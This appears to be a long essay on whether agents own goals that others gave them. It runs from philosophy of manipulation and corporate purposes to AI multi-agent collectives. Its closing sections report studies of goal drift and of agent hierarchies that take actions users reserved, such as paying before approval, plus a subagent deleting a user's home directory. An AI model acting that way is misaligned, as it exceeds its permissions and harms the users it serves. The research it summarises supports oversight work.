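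Philosophers have also invented cases in which only the way an agent was created might undermine responsibility. In one of Mele's, a goddess called Diana assembles the atoms of a fertilised egg so that the resulting man, Ernie, will perform a particular action thirty years later. She knows all the laws of nature and the state of the whole universe, so she can work out exactly what he will do. Ernie grows up to be thoughtful and self-controlled, and decides to perform the action after rational deliberation. The philosopher Stephen Kearns quotes the further detail that any unsheddable values Ernie has play no part in moving him to act. So if Ernie is not responsible, it cannot be for the reason Hakli and Mäkelä give for robots.

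*Compatibilists*, who think people can be responsible even if earlier events determine everything they do, often say that Ernie is responsible. Gudmunsen reports that the philosopher John Martin Fischer takes a soft line on adults whom neuroscientists manipulate, denying that they are responsible, and a hard line on people designed from the start, accepting that they can be. Fischer argues that nothing shows that a designed person's way of making decisions is not his own. In *Initial Design, Manipulation, and Moral Responsibility* (2021), Fischer agrees with Mele that responsibility depends on history but argues that compatibilists can meet the challenge Ernie presents.

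### Whether human genes and upbringing are different

People do not choose their genes or their parents, so the argument that robots are not responsible might apply to humans too. Hakli and Mäkelä reply that they object only to certain kinds of outside cause, and that engineering a robot is more like brainwashing than like an ordinary childhood.

Gudmunsen agrees that most designed agents lack autonomy, but he thinks this reply misses the objection. Someone who believes that Ernie is responsible may think that outside causes don't undermine responsibility, and ask what makes design different. Calling design a different *kind* of cause does not explain the difference.

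He therefore proposes one. He suggests that an agent is not autonomous in doing something if another agent's action is the *causal source* of what it does. Drawing on work by the philosophers Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias, he takes an action's causal source to be the cause with the strongest and most reliable connection to it. When you go home after work, the source is normally your decision, because in all sorts of circumstances you would have stayed if you had decided to. A friend's request may have influenced you, but whether you go home depends less reliably on the request than on your decision. If a determined kidnapper would have taken you home whatever you decided, the kidnapper would be the source.

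On this proposal, ordinary parents do not deprive their children of autonomy. Their choice to have a child does not reliably produce any particular action thirty years later, and the child's genes come from evolution and chance, which are not agents. Parents who indoctrinate a child in a cult may be the source of much of what the child does. A designer who chooses a machine's function and adjusts its parts until it performs that function usually has an even stronger influence. Gudmunsen concludes that all existing designed systems fail his condition, but he rejects the claim that design must undermine autonomy. If engineers let artificial agents evolve, evolution might be the source of the agents' actions, as it is of many human actions.

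The proposal is useful for analysing the seed collective because one can vary the possible causes separately. The collective's order for fresh seed at 93% depended on the figure in the target, so the operator, who wrote that figure, is a strong candidate for its source. The choice of grower depended much less on the operator's words and would have changed with the quotes. Gudmunsen would probably say that the collective's designers determined how it compares quotes. A collective that sometimes refused its operator's instructions after weighing them would be a harder case for him, because its own decision might be more strongly connected to the order than the operator's words were.

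The proposal also implies that Beth can still be autonomous if a freak electrical field rewires her brain exactly as the brainwashers did, because no agent caused the change. Gudmunsen accepts this implication, but few historical theorists will like it. Mele rejects it, and Hakli and Mäkelä say explicitly that their argument does not require the source of compulsion to be an agent, so they cannot use Gudmunsen's proposal to explain why genes are different from programming.

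They might instead point to the variety of human motives. A human baby is born with many drives and later acquires sympathies and loyalties that pull in different directions. The mercenary could turn against his father's values because some other part of him recoiled from killing. A robot with only one quantity to maximise has no other motive to oppose that goal, which is a good reason to doubt that it could ever reform. But an engineer could give a robot a dozen competing objectives, and a child could grow up with a single obsession. The difference lies in how the agent's motives are arranged now, so it belongs to a structural account and is not an objection to assigned objectives in general.

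### From not owning a goal to not having it

Even if Hakli and Mäkelä's argument holds for every robot and every AI collective, its conclusion is only about autonomy and moral responsibility. *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019) also concerns autonomy and moral responsibility, and adds that humans and robots cannot together form a morally responsible agent. Hakli and Mäkelä never conclude that robots have no goals. They grant robots beliefs, desires and intentions, and their argument depends on this, because a robot can possess an objective inauthentically only if the objective is one of its pro-attitudes.

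The same is true of the people in the thought experiments. The addict's craving makes him take the drug. Beth's new love of philosophy gets her to her desk every morning, and Mele's example depends on the brainwashers having succeeded in giving it to her.

Someone might still argue that machines are different. The addict and Beth each have many other attitudes, so each is already a person whom an alien desire can afflict. On this view, an unowned desire belongs to a person only because she has other desires that she owns. The AI collective has none, since its only motives may be those that the operator and the developers supplied. If we set aside everything it does not own, nothing seems to remain that could have a goal, apart from the people who wanted the seed kept alive. The target would then be the operator's goal alone, and the collective would be a means of carrying it out.

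This is the best case for inferring that an agent lacks any goal it does not own, but the argument requires the premise that nothing can have a goal unless it owns at least one of its motives. A hungry baby is a counterexample, because it wants milk even though it has not endorsed that desire, could not shed it, and did not arrange to have it. Frankfurt's wanton also has desires without identifying with any of them. Mele considers the innate values of the devil's creature compelled, but the creature still has them.

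A defender of the premise could say that the baby can have desires because of something else, such as feelings or a body that it has to keep alive. That may be right, but then the collective lacks the target because it has no feelings or no life to maintain, and it would still lack the target even if it had chosen that target freely. In *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) argues that existing AI systems have no mental states at all, whether one attributes them by interpreting behaviour or by looking for internal representations. If her argument succeeds, the collective does not have the target, and no claim about ownership is needed to show this.

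One could also appeal to Gudmunsen's causal sources to argue that if the operator is the source of everything the collective does, perhaps the only goal behind its conduct is the operator's. But causing a state is different from being in it. The dean caused Beth to want to spend her life on philosophy, but he may have no interest in philosophy himself. The inference is more plausible when the operator has to direct every step. But then the reason for denying that the collective has the goal is that it can't pursue the goal without help, which would be just as true if it had thought of the goal itself.

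### Two collectives with the same target

Suppose a northern and a southern region each have an AI collective that looks after a seed store. The northern operator wrote a target into the task specification: keep 95% of the collection able to germinate, at the lowest cost. The southern operator asked only for somebody to take care of the seed. The southern collective spent a winter comparing germination records with the price of growing fresh seed, decided on the same target, and wrote it into its own task specification in the same words. The software later discarded all earlier messages.

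The two collectives now run on copies of the same models. Their files match word for word, and neither has any record of who chose the target. They have the same permission to change it and would respond the same way to any argument for doing so.

On Frankfurt's account, either both collectives own the target or neither does. Mele's condition might distinguish between them if neither can now shed the target, because the northern collective has it as a result of something its operator did, while the southern collective arranged it for itself, like the gambler who hired the hypnotist. Hakli and Mäkelä would probably deny that either collective owns its target, since the southern collective chose its own only to carry out a broader objective that somebody else supplied.

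Suppose the southern collective owns the target and the northern one does not. To conclude that only the southern collective *has* it, we would need a reason to think that a system's goals can depend on its past. An etiological view provides such a reason, but a winter's deliberation might include neither the selection nor the learning that such a view requires.

The difference in their histories could still affect who is responsible for the results. Suppose both collectives hire the cheapest grower, and his price turns out to be low because he lets pesticide run into a village's well. List's conditions for responsibility do not mention history, so under them either both collectives are responsible or neither is. A historical theorist could excuse the northern collective but not the southern one. She could also hold the northern operator, who wrote "at the lowest cost" and said nothing about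 wells, more responsible than the southern operator. She could still explain both collectives' choice of grower by the same goal, which was to keep the seed alive as cheaply as possible.

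## How a founder's purpose can become a corporation's own

The founders of the seed company wrote one sentence about germination. Other people have to put it into practice by ordering tests and paying growers, and the target can change in the process.

Suppose the directors start with a policy that the laboratory will sample a fifth of the collection every year. The company will grow fresh seed of any crop whose germination rate falls below 96%, a threshold that leaves a small margin. The directors set aside a yearly budget for growers and promise the collection manager a bonus whenever the sampled crops average more than 95%. The manager draws up a schedule, and a technician who has never seen the certificate of incorporation counts the sprouts.

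Once all this is running, the purpose clause has little effect on daily operations. The company would go on as before if someone deleted the clause from the state's records, but it would stop ordering fresh seed if someone deleted the growers' budget. On a functionalist view, the company's motivational state is therefore spread over its policies, budgets and incentives. The clause matters most when these conflict. For example, the bonus gives the manager a reason to sample the crops that always sprout. Directors who notice this can check the bonus scheme against the charter and change it. If nobody checks and the company keeps paying the bonus, its goal may become good test results, regardless of the purpose the founders filed.

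### French's account of a corporate decision

Peter French uses a company's "internal decision structure" to explain how the acts of all these people can amount to an act of the company. In his 1979 article *The Corporation as a Moral Person*, he imagines three Gulf Oil executives deciding whether the company will join a uranium cartel. They have many reports from other departments, including legal opinions, financial forecasts and contingency plans. One employee may have slanted a report for private reasons, but the other reports dilute the effect. The three executives have authority under the company's flow chart to settle the matter by a vote, so their vote is Gulf Oil's decision.

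French also requires the decision to fit the company's policy. If the seed company's directors follow every procedure and vote to buy a racehorse, the purchase still carries out no company policy. An order for fresh barley seed does carry out a company policy, so French would say that the company places it for a reason of its own. The founders may have supplied the policy, but his account does not depend on who wrote it.

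According to Mäkelä's dissertation, *Collective Responsibility: Against Collectivism* (2013), French holds that a moral agent must be able to respond to ethical criticism by changing intentions and behaviour that harm others. If growing fresh seed so often turned out to be poisoning a river, a company that could never relax its 95% target might fail this condition, however intelligently it pursued the target.

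### Who may change a charter

The founders of a Delaware corporation can amend the purpose in its certificate on their own only until the company receives payment for its stock. If directors are already in place during that period, they hold this power instead. After that, the board has to pass a resolution that sets out the new wording and declares it advisable, and the stockholders then vote. The amendment normally needs a majority of all the shares entitled to vote, so not voting has the same effect as voting against it.

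Founders who want their purpose to last can make it harder to change. For example, they might write into the certificate of incorporation that changing the purpose takes 90% of the votes. A bare majority cannot repeal this rule first, because Delaware law requires the same 90% to repeal it.

A purpose clause gives weaker protection against the company's own managers. If they start selling ice cream from the seed freezers, the company's contracts with the ice-cream shops are generally valid, even though selling ice cream is outside its purpose. Someone has to go to court to enforce the clause. A stockholder can ask for an order stopping the sales, and the company can sue the managers for its losses.

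In *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819), the United States Supreme Court considered whether a state government could rewrite a corporation's charter. The British crown had chartered the college in 1769 to educate Native American and English youth, under twelve trustees. In 1816 New Hampshire passed laws that raised the number of trustees to 21, let the governor and his council appoint the new ones, and set up a board of overseers with power over the trustees' main decisions. The old trustees sued to recover the college's records and seal from William Woodward, its former treasurer, who had sided with the state. The Court ruled for the trustees, and Chief Justice John Marshall held that the charter was a contract, which the Constitution barred New Hampshire from impairing. Justice Joseph Story added that a legislature could keep the power to amend a charter if it reserved that power when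 granting it, and states, including Delaware, later did so.

Marshall described the college in two ways that suggest different answers about whose purpose it served. He called it the assignee of its donors' rights. If a lender assigns a debt to a bank, the borrower owes the money to the bank, so by analogy the donors' claim to have their money spent on education now belonged to the college. But he also wrote that the college gives out the donors' bounty "as they would themselves have distributed it, had they been immortal", which makes the college sound like the donors' deputy. The judgment determined who could interfere with the college, not whether the college had goals.

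### Why stockholders cannot take their money back

A company will struggle to pursue a purpose if investors can withdraw the assets it needs whenever they like. In a traditional partnership, a partner who wanted to leave could often force the others to pay out his share or wind up the business. A stockholder in a corporation has no general right to withdraw what he put in. He can sell his shares, but the company keeps the capital. The legal scholar Margaret Blair calls this *locking in* capital, and argues that it helped nineteenth-century businesses make long-lived, specialised investments.

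Suppose ten people each put $1 million into the seed company, which spends most of it on cold stores. Three years later, one of them needs cash and thinks the project is a waste. He can sell his shares if he finds a buyer, but he can't make the company sell a store to repay him. The company can therefore keep pursuing its target after some of its investors no longer care about that target.

Lock-in constrains stockholders much less when they act together. They can elect directors who will pay out more in dividends, and a majority can approve the board's proposal to dissolve the company. So the target may depend on the continuing support of enough investors, though not of every one.

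### Mäkelä's argument that the members stay in control

Pekka Mäkelä thinks a group's purpose always remains under its members' control. He grants that groups can be agents, but argued in 2007 that it would be unfair to hold them morally responsible in their own right. His dissertation compares them to children and mentally ill people, who are also agents it would be unfair to hold responsible.

Pettit, his main opponent, takes the gap between a group's attitudes and its members' as a sign of the group's independence. When the three directors committed their company to a warehouse that none of them wanted, the company seemed to have a mind of its own. Hakli and Mäkelä, summarising the 2007 argument, reply that the members have good reason to want such gaps and design the group to produce them. The directors chose to vote point by point, perhaps because they preferred a consistent company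 to one that mirrored their opinions. If so, the unwanted warehouse resulted from how they chose to run the company.

The argument next claims that the purpose for which people create a group becomes the core of what the group values. The group's decision procedure is the closest thing it has to critical reflection, and it also works from that purpose. When the seed company reviews its policies, for instance, it asks whether they keep the seed alive. The group can also act only through its members' intentional acts. The manager who signs an order for seed controls her own hand and knows what she is signing.

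A chartered company fits Mäkelä's account awkwardly, because the roles he gives to "the members" are split among different people. The founders had the purpose, but they have left. The manager who signs the orders may have joined for the salary, and some of the stockholders may never have seen a cold store. Under Delaware law, the directors must propose any amendment to the purpose and the stockholders must then approve it. Mäkelä could answer, correctly, that all these people *together* still control the company. But a company that nobody can redirect alone is less like a puppet than his argument suggests.

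Like the later argument about robots, this one concerns responsibility, and leaves open whether the company has goals.

### Hess's reply that corporations act from their own commitments

In *The free will of corporations (and other collectives)*, Hess (2014) answers the charge that corporations are puppets controlled by others. She argues that a corporation has its own *rational point of view*, a set of commitments that guides its members' work, and that it acts freely when it acts from these commitments. This depends on what the members do, whatever they want. They need not know that they are acting on a corporate commitment, as long as they would not have acted as they did without it. The technician who has never read the certificate meets this condition if she counts sprouts only because the company is committed to healthy seed.

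A company's commitments can arise from members' explicit reasoning about what it should do, from its culture, or from *distributed decision-making*. Hormio (2024), *Collective Agents as Moral Actors*, describes the last as a process in which several employees make small changes while carrying out a plan. Each change makes sense where it occurs, but together they alter the original commitment. At the seed company, the laboratory might test rare crops less often to save money, the sales team might ask for more seed of popular varieties, and the accounts department might delay payments to specialist growers. After five years, the company would be committed to keeping the seed that sells, although nobody had decided this and the founders' clause was unchanged.

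Hess says that a belief forced on a corporation in violation of its existing commitments remains external to it, like a belief instilled in a person by brainwashing or hypnosis. A new company has no commitments for its founders to violate, so on this test its founding purpose is not external. A new purpose would be external if a property developer bought the seed company and ordered it to turn its cold stores into flats at once. Hess thinks such sudden reversals are extremely unusual, because even a new chief executive has to work with the commitments and structures already in place.

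On her view, a purpose can also be legally valid without being the company's own. She counts as members the people whose actions consistently shape the corporate point of view and are shaped by it. These are mostly employees, and a stockholder who votes once a year hardly qualifies. Suppose an activist investor wins control of the board and rewrites the seed company's purpose although everyone who works there resists. The amendment could satisfy Delaware's rules and still be, for a while, something outsiders had imposed on the company.

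### The restaurant that two managers hijack

Hess's emphasis on gradual change may not be enough to distinguish a company's own goals from its managers' private ones. Altner (2022), in *Group Agency, Constitutivism and Responsibility*, imagines a restaurant chain called Vienna Schnitzel. Two of its three chief executives, Bob and Sue, run the day-to-day business. They agree to buy all the chain's pork from their friend Jane at double the market price, and Jane secretly passes some of her profit back to them. The company's rules let Bob and Sue make such decisions if they both agree, and the kitchen staff carry them out.

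Altner thinks buying the pork is not the chain's own action, because Bob and Sue have taken over the chain. He compares them with neuroscientists who use radio signals to control a man's reasoning and make him commit murder. But accounts that derive a group's attitudes from its members' attitudes and its procedures seem to imply that the chain itself wanted the pork. Altner attributes such accounts to List and Pettit, French, and Hess.

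French could object that the purchase violates company policy. Altner would answer that Bob and Sue can change the policy first by agreeing to give more weight to their own enrichment. Hess could object that the new goal does not grow out of the chain's earlier commitments. Altner replies that the two managers might gradually weaken those commitments until it does. He also considers whether the chain could have bound itself at its founding to protect its own interests, but he thinks a company can discard or reinterpret any commitment that rests only on its own decision.

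Altner therefore looks for an end that the managers cannot vote away, and finds one outside the company, in American law. The *business judgment rule* protects directors who act in good faith and reasonably believe they are serving the corporation's best interests. If their decision turns out badly, the corporation usually bears the loss. Directors who make deals for their own benefit lose this protection, and the corporation can cancel the deal. Bob and Sue cannot escape the rule by declaring that the chain's interests are the same as theirs. He adds that social practices must also support the legal text.

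This rule is better evidence of how courts divide responsibility than of what a company wants. It may determine only who pays for the pork, not whose action the purchase was. For example, a person who signs a contract selling himself into slavery has really signed it, although the law treats it as void. Altner answers that the signer was in control of himself and the restaurant chain was not, but that reply works only if one already agrees that the chain wasn't in control.

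Mäkelä treats the founders' influence over a group's core values as a threat to its autonomy. But on Altner's proposal, a group needs some core that no faction can change alone, because otherwise it can become a puppet of its own members. The seed company's purpose clause could be such a core. If a manager let the seed die so he could sell the freezers to his cousin, he would be acting against the company's purpose even if every employee had agreed. The board and stockholders together can still amend the clause, so the company does not have to be stuck with its target in the way that worried Mele.

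### Groups that exist for their creators' ends

Parents usually expect their children to develop their own ends, whereas founders want their company to serve ends the founders already have. In *Collectives' and Individuals' Obligations*, Collins and Lawford-Smith (2015) consider this difference as an objection to their view that groups can have the same kinds of moral obligation as individuals. They cite the philosopher Peter Singer, who thinks an art gallery could not properly spend its funds on the global poor, because people set it up and gave it money for a different purpose.

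Collins and Lawford-Smith call the ends for which people create a group its *constitutive ends*. They reply that individuals have less choice about their own deepest ends than we like to think. Many forces besides free choice shape a person's character, which tends to become harder to change with age. But groups can change even their constitutive ends. A firm can move into a new product and later make nothing else, and a state can replace central planning with free markets. Such a change is the group's own choice if it comes from the group's own decision procedure.

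Hormio thinks collectives regularly revise their goals. She describes a bakery, Chez Louis, whose managers are deciding whether to sell biscuits. They ask what would suit the bakery, given its customers, competitors and traditions, rather than whether they like biscuits themselves. When they decide to go ahead, the bakery's plans change, but it still aims to sell the best baked goods it can at an affordable price.

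This example is less radical than a state abandoning central planning, because the new goal serves an old one. It also shows why the power to change goals may not satisfy Mäkelä. If the founders' larger purpose guides every revision, the founders still influence the company's later goals. But a grown daughter who changes careers may also judge her options by standards she learned from her parents, and few people would say this makes her new career her parents' goal rather than her own.

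### Ludwig's denial that corporations have minds

The philosopher Kirk Ludwig rejects the idea that a company has goals distinct from those of the people in it. In *Do corporations have minds of their own?* (2017), he offers what he calls a deflationary account of talk about a corporation's beliefs and goals. He starts from the fact that a corporation can keep the same structure while one set of people after another fills its posts, which makes it tempting to say that the corporation has beliefs and goals that none of these people have.

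Ludwig bases it on *status functions*, which things have because people collectively accept that they have them. A banknote can be used to buy bread because people accept it as money, and the note itself doesn't have to do anything. A referee's function also depends on people's acceptance, but she can perform it only by making decisions. Ludwig calls such a position a *status role*. A seed company's manager likewise exercises her own agency when she orders barley as part of her job. On this account, "the company ordered barley" describes what people did in their roles, and we don't need to add a corporate mind that wanted barley.

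Ludwig can accept that the company keeps buying seed long after its founders have died. New directors take up the old roles and accept their rules, so living people always have the relevant intentions. Suppose every director privately considers the 95% target wasteful. Each intends to do the job properly, but none wants 95% for its own sake. A functionalist will say that the target is a goal of the company, because it explains a pattern of orders that continues as directors come and go. For Ludwig, the pattern would still be people doing their jobs. The functionalist explains the company's behaviour over decades more simply, but that doesn't prove that the company has a mind besides those of its directors.

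If Ludwig is right, the seed company has no goal of its own, whoever thought of the target.

### The March of Dimes after polio

The March of Dimes has pursued both a purpose its founders gave it and one it later adopted. President Franklin Roosevelt, who had lost the use of his legs to an illness doctors diagnosed as polio, founded it in 1938 as the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis. His former law partner, Basil O'Connor, ran it. Volunteers across the country collected small donations, which the foundation spent on patient care and research. It paid for much of Jonas Salk's work on a vaccine and for the huge field trial that tested it. In April 1955, ten years after Roosevelt's death, researchers announced that the vaccine worked. Polio cases in the United States fell from about 58,000 in 1952 to fewer than 6,000 in 1957.

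The foundation had nearly achieved its purpose and could have finished the vaccination campaign, provided for the remaining patients and closed. Instead, in July 1958, O'Connor announced that the foundation would also work on birth defects, arthritis and diseases caused by viruses. It dropped "for Infantile Paralysis" from its name. It later gave up arthritis, concentrated on birth defects, and in this century made premature birth a major concern.

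The foundation was a New York charity, so it had no stockholders to consult, and its trustees could not divide its assets among themselves. The trustees and national officers set its policy, while the local chapters that raised the money worked as branches of the national organisation. A charity's leaders can therefore redirect it without asking its donors, although New York today requires them to get approval from the attorney general or a court before changing the purposes in its certificate of incorporation.

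One view is that the foundation had a goal of its own only from 1958, when it chose its purpose for itself. *Responsibility of Groups* supports part of this view. It borrows the philosopher Robert Kane's idea that people can be responsible for acts that flow from their character if they formed that character through earlier free acts ("self-forming" actions). The equivalent for a group is a collective decision about its *ethos*, its basic goals and values. The 1958 decision seems to be a good example, which is a reason to say that the foundation owned its new purpose more fully than its old one.

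It doesn't follow that the foundation lacked the old goal. Before 1955 it looked for ways to prevent polio, backed research that seemed promising and organised a trial to find out whether the vaccine worked. Functionalists take this kind of flexible behaviour as evidence of a goal. After 1958 it worked on birth defects in much the same way, with the same staff and fundraising methods. Like the violinist whose mother chose her instrument, the foundation could have a goal that someone else had picked.

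The change does raise doubts about *which* goal the foundation had before the vaccine. An organisation that wanted only to end polio would have had little reason to take up arthritis. Perhaps it had also come to want to improve children's health, or to keep its volunteers and offices going. It could equally have acquired a new goal only when the old one was nearly achieved. Its behaviour before 1955 fits all of these possibilities, because until then anything that helped to defeat polio also served children's health and kept the foundation busy.

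Ludwig could say that O'Connor and his colleagues wanted to defeat polio before 1955 and to prevent birth defects after 1958, but that the foundation itself had no goal at either time. This answer is more plausible because O'Connor helped to set up the foundation and was still in charge twenty years later. The 1958 decision would be better evidence of the foundation's independence from its founders if none of them had taken part in it. But if organisations can have goals at all, the foundation's record supports saying that it had each of these goals in turn, although Roosevelt had supplied the first and its own leaders chose the second.

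## How an operator's objective enters an AI collective, and where it resides

The founders' purpose reached the seed company's technicians through policies, budgets and a bonus scheme, and it could change at each step. In the AI collective, different authors, some of them programs, write the series of texts that carries the operator's target to the workers.

### The layers at which people and programs set goals

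The developers who train the collective's language models are the first to shape its conduct, and they have probably never heard of the seed store. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes the usual stages of training. A model first learns to predict text. Its developers then reward it for following instructions and ethical guidelines, and for solving problems whose answers a computer can check, such as writing code that passes a set of tests. Arbel and colleagues think this last kind of training leaves models inclined to pursue objectives, not just able to.

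Next, the application's developer adds instructions through a *system prompt*, a fixed text that the software gives the model in every job. The developer might use it to tell the agents which tools to use and to forbid them to pay an invoice twice. The operator's task specification, with its 95% target, comes after the system prompt.

After that, programs write the goals. The lead agent turns the target into subgoals, such as testing the barley by Friday, and puts each one in a worker's prompt. Workers can also set goals for each other through messages. A worker that finds the grain store damp might ask another to get quotes for a dryer, though the operator never mentioned one.

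The layers can conflict. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) had models manage a simulated investment fund, giving them a system prompt to maximise profit and then a user message to minimise carbon emissions. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually followed the user. Which instruction a model follows therefore depends partly on how its developer trained it.

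The layers also last for different lengths of time:

| Layer | Author | Location | After the task ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Model developer | The model's weights | Remains, and affects every later job |
| Developer instructions | Maker of the application | System prompt | Remain until somebody edits them |
| Task specification | Operator | Prompt or file | The text may remain, but no agent is acting on it |
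| Subgoals | Lead agent | The lead's plan and the workers' prompts | Disappear, unless the software saved them |
| Messages | Any agent | The agents' contexts and the shared memory | Only what reached the shared memory remains |

The layers that last longest have nothing to do with seed, and those that mention it may disappear when the operator closes the job. If the operator restarts the collective every spring with the same file and shared memory, the target lasts as long as the file does, much as the company's purpose lasts as long as its certificate.

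### Three places where the target might have its effect

The objective may guide the collective as a whole. In that case, the lead agent uses it to plan, the workers check their results against it, and the agents correct one another when their work departs from it.

The operator's objective may instead steer only the lead. The workers then follow their prompts, and would let the seed die just as readily if the lead asked.

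The operator's objective may also have no effect on what the collective does. The operator wants 95% and has typed it in, but the lead has misread it or left it out of its plan. The collective might still order fresh seed, perhaps because its models were trained on many documents in which genebanks do so.

An observer who only watches the orders may not be able to tell these cases apart. Someone who interferes with the collective has a better chance:

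| Intervention | If the target steers the whole collective | If it steers only the lead | If it steers nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change 95% to 90% halfway through | Orders fall, whichever agent reads the new figure first | Orders fall only once the lead has read the new figure | Orders stay the same |
| Remove the lead | The workers reorganise and keep pursuing the target | The workers finish their subtasks and stop | Work may stop or go on, whatever the germination rate |
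| Replace a worker with a careless one | Any of the other agents may catch its mistakes | Only the lead catches its mistakes | No agent catches mistakes that matter only to the target |
| Delete the original instruction | The collective carries on from its procedures and other copies | The collective carries on while the lead's plan contains the target | Orders stay the same |

Deleting the instruction is the easiest test to misread, because a collective may carry on either because it has thoroughly absorbed the target or because it never used the target. Changing the target figure everywhere it appears shows which explanation is correct.

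Removing the lead shows where the target is located, but not whose goal it is. A woman with a frontal lobe injury may stop carrying out her plans, but the plans were hers, not her frontal lobe's. Under Jørgensen and colleagues' behavioural definition, a collective could have the goal even if only one component stored it, provided that the joint actions adapted in the right way. The case for attributing the goal to the lead alone is stronger when the workers are passive tools, and weaker when their own dispositions regularly change the outcome, because then nobody can predict what the collective will do from the lead's plan.

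### Catalogues of failure

Early research on groups of language models mostly recorded failures. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied seven popular frameworks on more than 200 tasks, with six expert annotators, and sorted the failures into 14 kinds. Two of these concern lost objectives. In one, the system disobeys the task specification, as when a user asked for a chess program that accepted ordinary chess notation and the agents delivered one that required the coordinates of squares. In the other, called task derailment, the agents stray from the task altogether.

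The chess agents pursued something close to the assigned objective. They might have lost the detail about notation, or they might have kept it and lacked the skill to act on it, and a catalogue of failures often doesn't show which. Cemri and colleagues ran a more informative experiment, in which they added a step that checked the product against the user's overall objective, and success rates rose. If repeating the objective at the end improves the result, the objective was not fully guiding the work before.

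*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *goal drift* for cases in which a temporary subgoal displaces the overall goal. In one example, a verifier keeps rejecting answers that already meet the user's request, because its role is to admit only answers that are beyond doubt. The searchers repeatedly redo their work, and a task that had succeeded can end in failure. At the seed store, a worker told to check laboratory results might likewise demand so many retests that no grower ever received an order.

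Shen and colleagues added a supervising agent that saw the overall goal and could step in when the work strayed from it. In a system with five roles, the supervisor made performance worse before training but improved it by 5.34 points after reinforcement learning. For single agents on seven question-answering benchmarks, the untrained supervisor added 1.84 points and the trained one 6.66, with slightly less than one intervention per task. These gains are modest, perhaps because the agents were already following the overall goal in most of their work, though some of the remaining failures may have had causes that reminding agents of the goal could not fix.

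### Goal drift in single agents

The most carefully controlled experiments test one agent at a time. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put each model in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt gave it one goal, either to maximise profit or to minimise carbon emissions. The model then received news articles and emails that pressured it to pursue the other goal but never ordered it to switch. Each stock it could buy served one goal or the other.

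One of the paper's drift scores compares two runs. If an agent puts 80% of its available money into the right stocks when nobody pressures it, and 60% when somebody does, its score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. When the prompt stated the goal plainly, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to seek profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to cut emissions. A more emphatic prompt, which called the goal the agent's "one and only goal", greatly reduced the drift.

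In a harder version, the agent had to pursue profit until the fund reached a set size and then return to its main goal of cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini strayed substantially from the main goal after only 16 rounds of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after 64 rounds, though in the hardest conditions it failed to sell a few it already held.

To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues then replaced the profit-seeking rounds with an equally long stretch of one repeated token. Most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the instruction alone was not the cause. When they instead filled the rounds with nonsense replies by the agent, performance got worse as the nonsense accumulated. This suggests that the agents were copying the pattern of their earlier behaviour, although most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

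All four of those models date from 2024. Menon and colleagues repeated the experiment with models from 2025, keeping GPT-4o mini for comparison. Every model except GPT-4o mini showed almost no drift over 30 rounds of pressure. The researchers also ran versions of two of the tests that could locate the seed target.

In one test, which resembles replacing a worker, newer models took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 rounds. The new models could read everything it had done. Several that had been reliable on their own, including Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash, continued in the wrong direction. GPT-5.1 was the only model that recovered consistently across all the settings. In a second simulation, where the agent had to order the queue in an emergency room, most models recovered well, so recovery depends a good deal on the task.

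In the other test, a model pursued profit for 15 rounds before the experimenters edited its system prompt, unannounced, to tell it to minimise emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, as did the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before it answers. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal.

An operator would call that a failure. A functionalist might say that the old goal had become a state of the agent, because it persisted after the text that created it was removed. But Arike and colleagues' results suggest another explanation, that the agent was continuing the pattern in its own transcript. One could test which explanation is right by making the old pattern unprofitable. The agent would then change its purchases if it had the goal of profit, but not if it was repeating itself.

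Menon and colleagues also saw models that identified the correct goal but failed to pursue it. These models put new money into profitable stocks but kept the environmental stocks they already had. A system can therefore represent an objective correctly without being fully in the corresponding motivational state. List and Pettit's account allows for this gap between an attitude and its object.

It is unclear how far these results apply to collectives. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) argues that interaction can make an agent's existing failures more or less common and can also create new ones. A worker at the seed store usually gets a short prompt, so it has little past behaviour to copy. The lead has the longest record, so it may be the most likely to copy its past behaviour. A new lead that reads its predecessor's notes is much like the models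 that took over from GPT-4o mini. But none of the single-agent experiments has one agent restate the goal for another.

### What survives when one agent instructs another

In July 2026, a user asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, to clean up one project directory. A subagent ran a command that deleted most of the user's home directory. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites this incident as an example of how delegation can preserve a goal but lose the limits on it.

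Xu and colleagues wrote 600 office tasks in fields such as finance, healthcare and law. Each contains work to do and actions that the user has reserved. In one task, the agents must check pending payments to suppliers and prepare a batch, but must not pay anyone before the user approves. The agents have tools for both preparing and paying the batch, and nobody tries to trick them. Xu and colleagues ran the tasks with a single agent, with networks of peers, and with hierarchies in which one to three levels of supervisors passed work down to the agents that used the tools.

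Averaged over five models, the hierarchies completed all the required work in 97.1% of tasks, compared with 86.1% for the peer networks. But they took a reserved action in 11.7% of tasks, compared with 0.7% for the peer networks and 0.4% for single agents. The hierarchies' rate rose from 2.7% with one level of supervisors to 19.8% with three. A model's good behaviour on its own is therefore poor evidence that a hierarchy built from it will behave well.

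More than seven in ten of the lost limits had weakened or disappeared at the first handoff, when the top agent restated the user's request.

Xu and colleagues also changed the workers while keeping the same lead. GPT-5.4 Nano is a smaller, cheaper model than Sol. The figures below are averages over the four kinds of hierarchy they tested:

| Lead | Workers | Limit weakened or lost before it reached the worker | Reserved action taken |
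|---|---|---|---|
| Sol | Sol | 46.5% | 1.0% |
| Sol | Nano | 50.9% | 24.9% |
| Nano | Nano | 1.7% | 9.4% |

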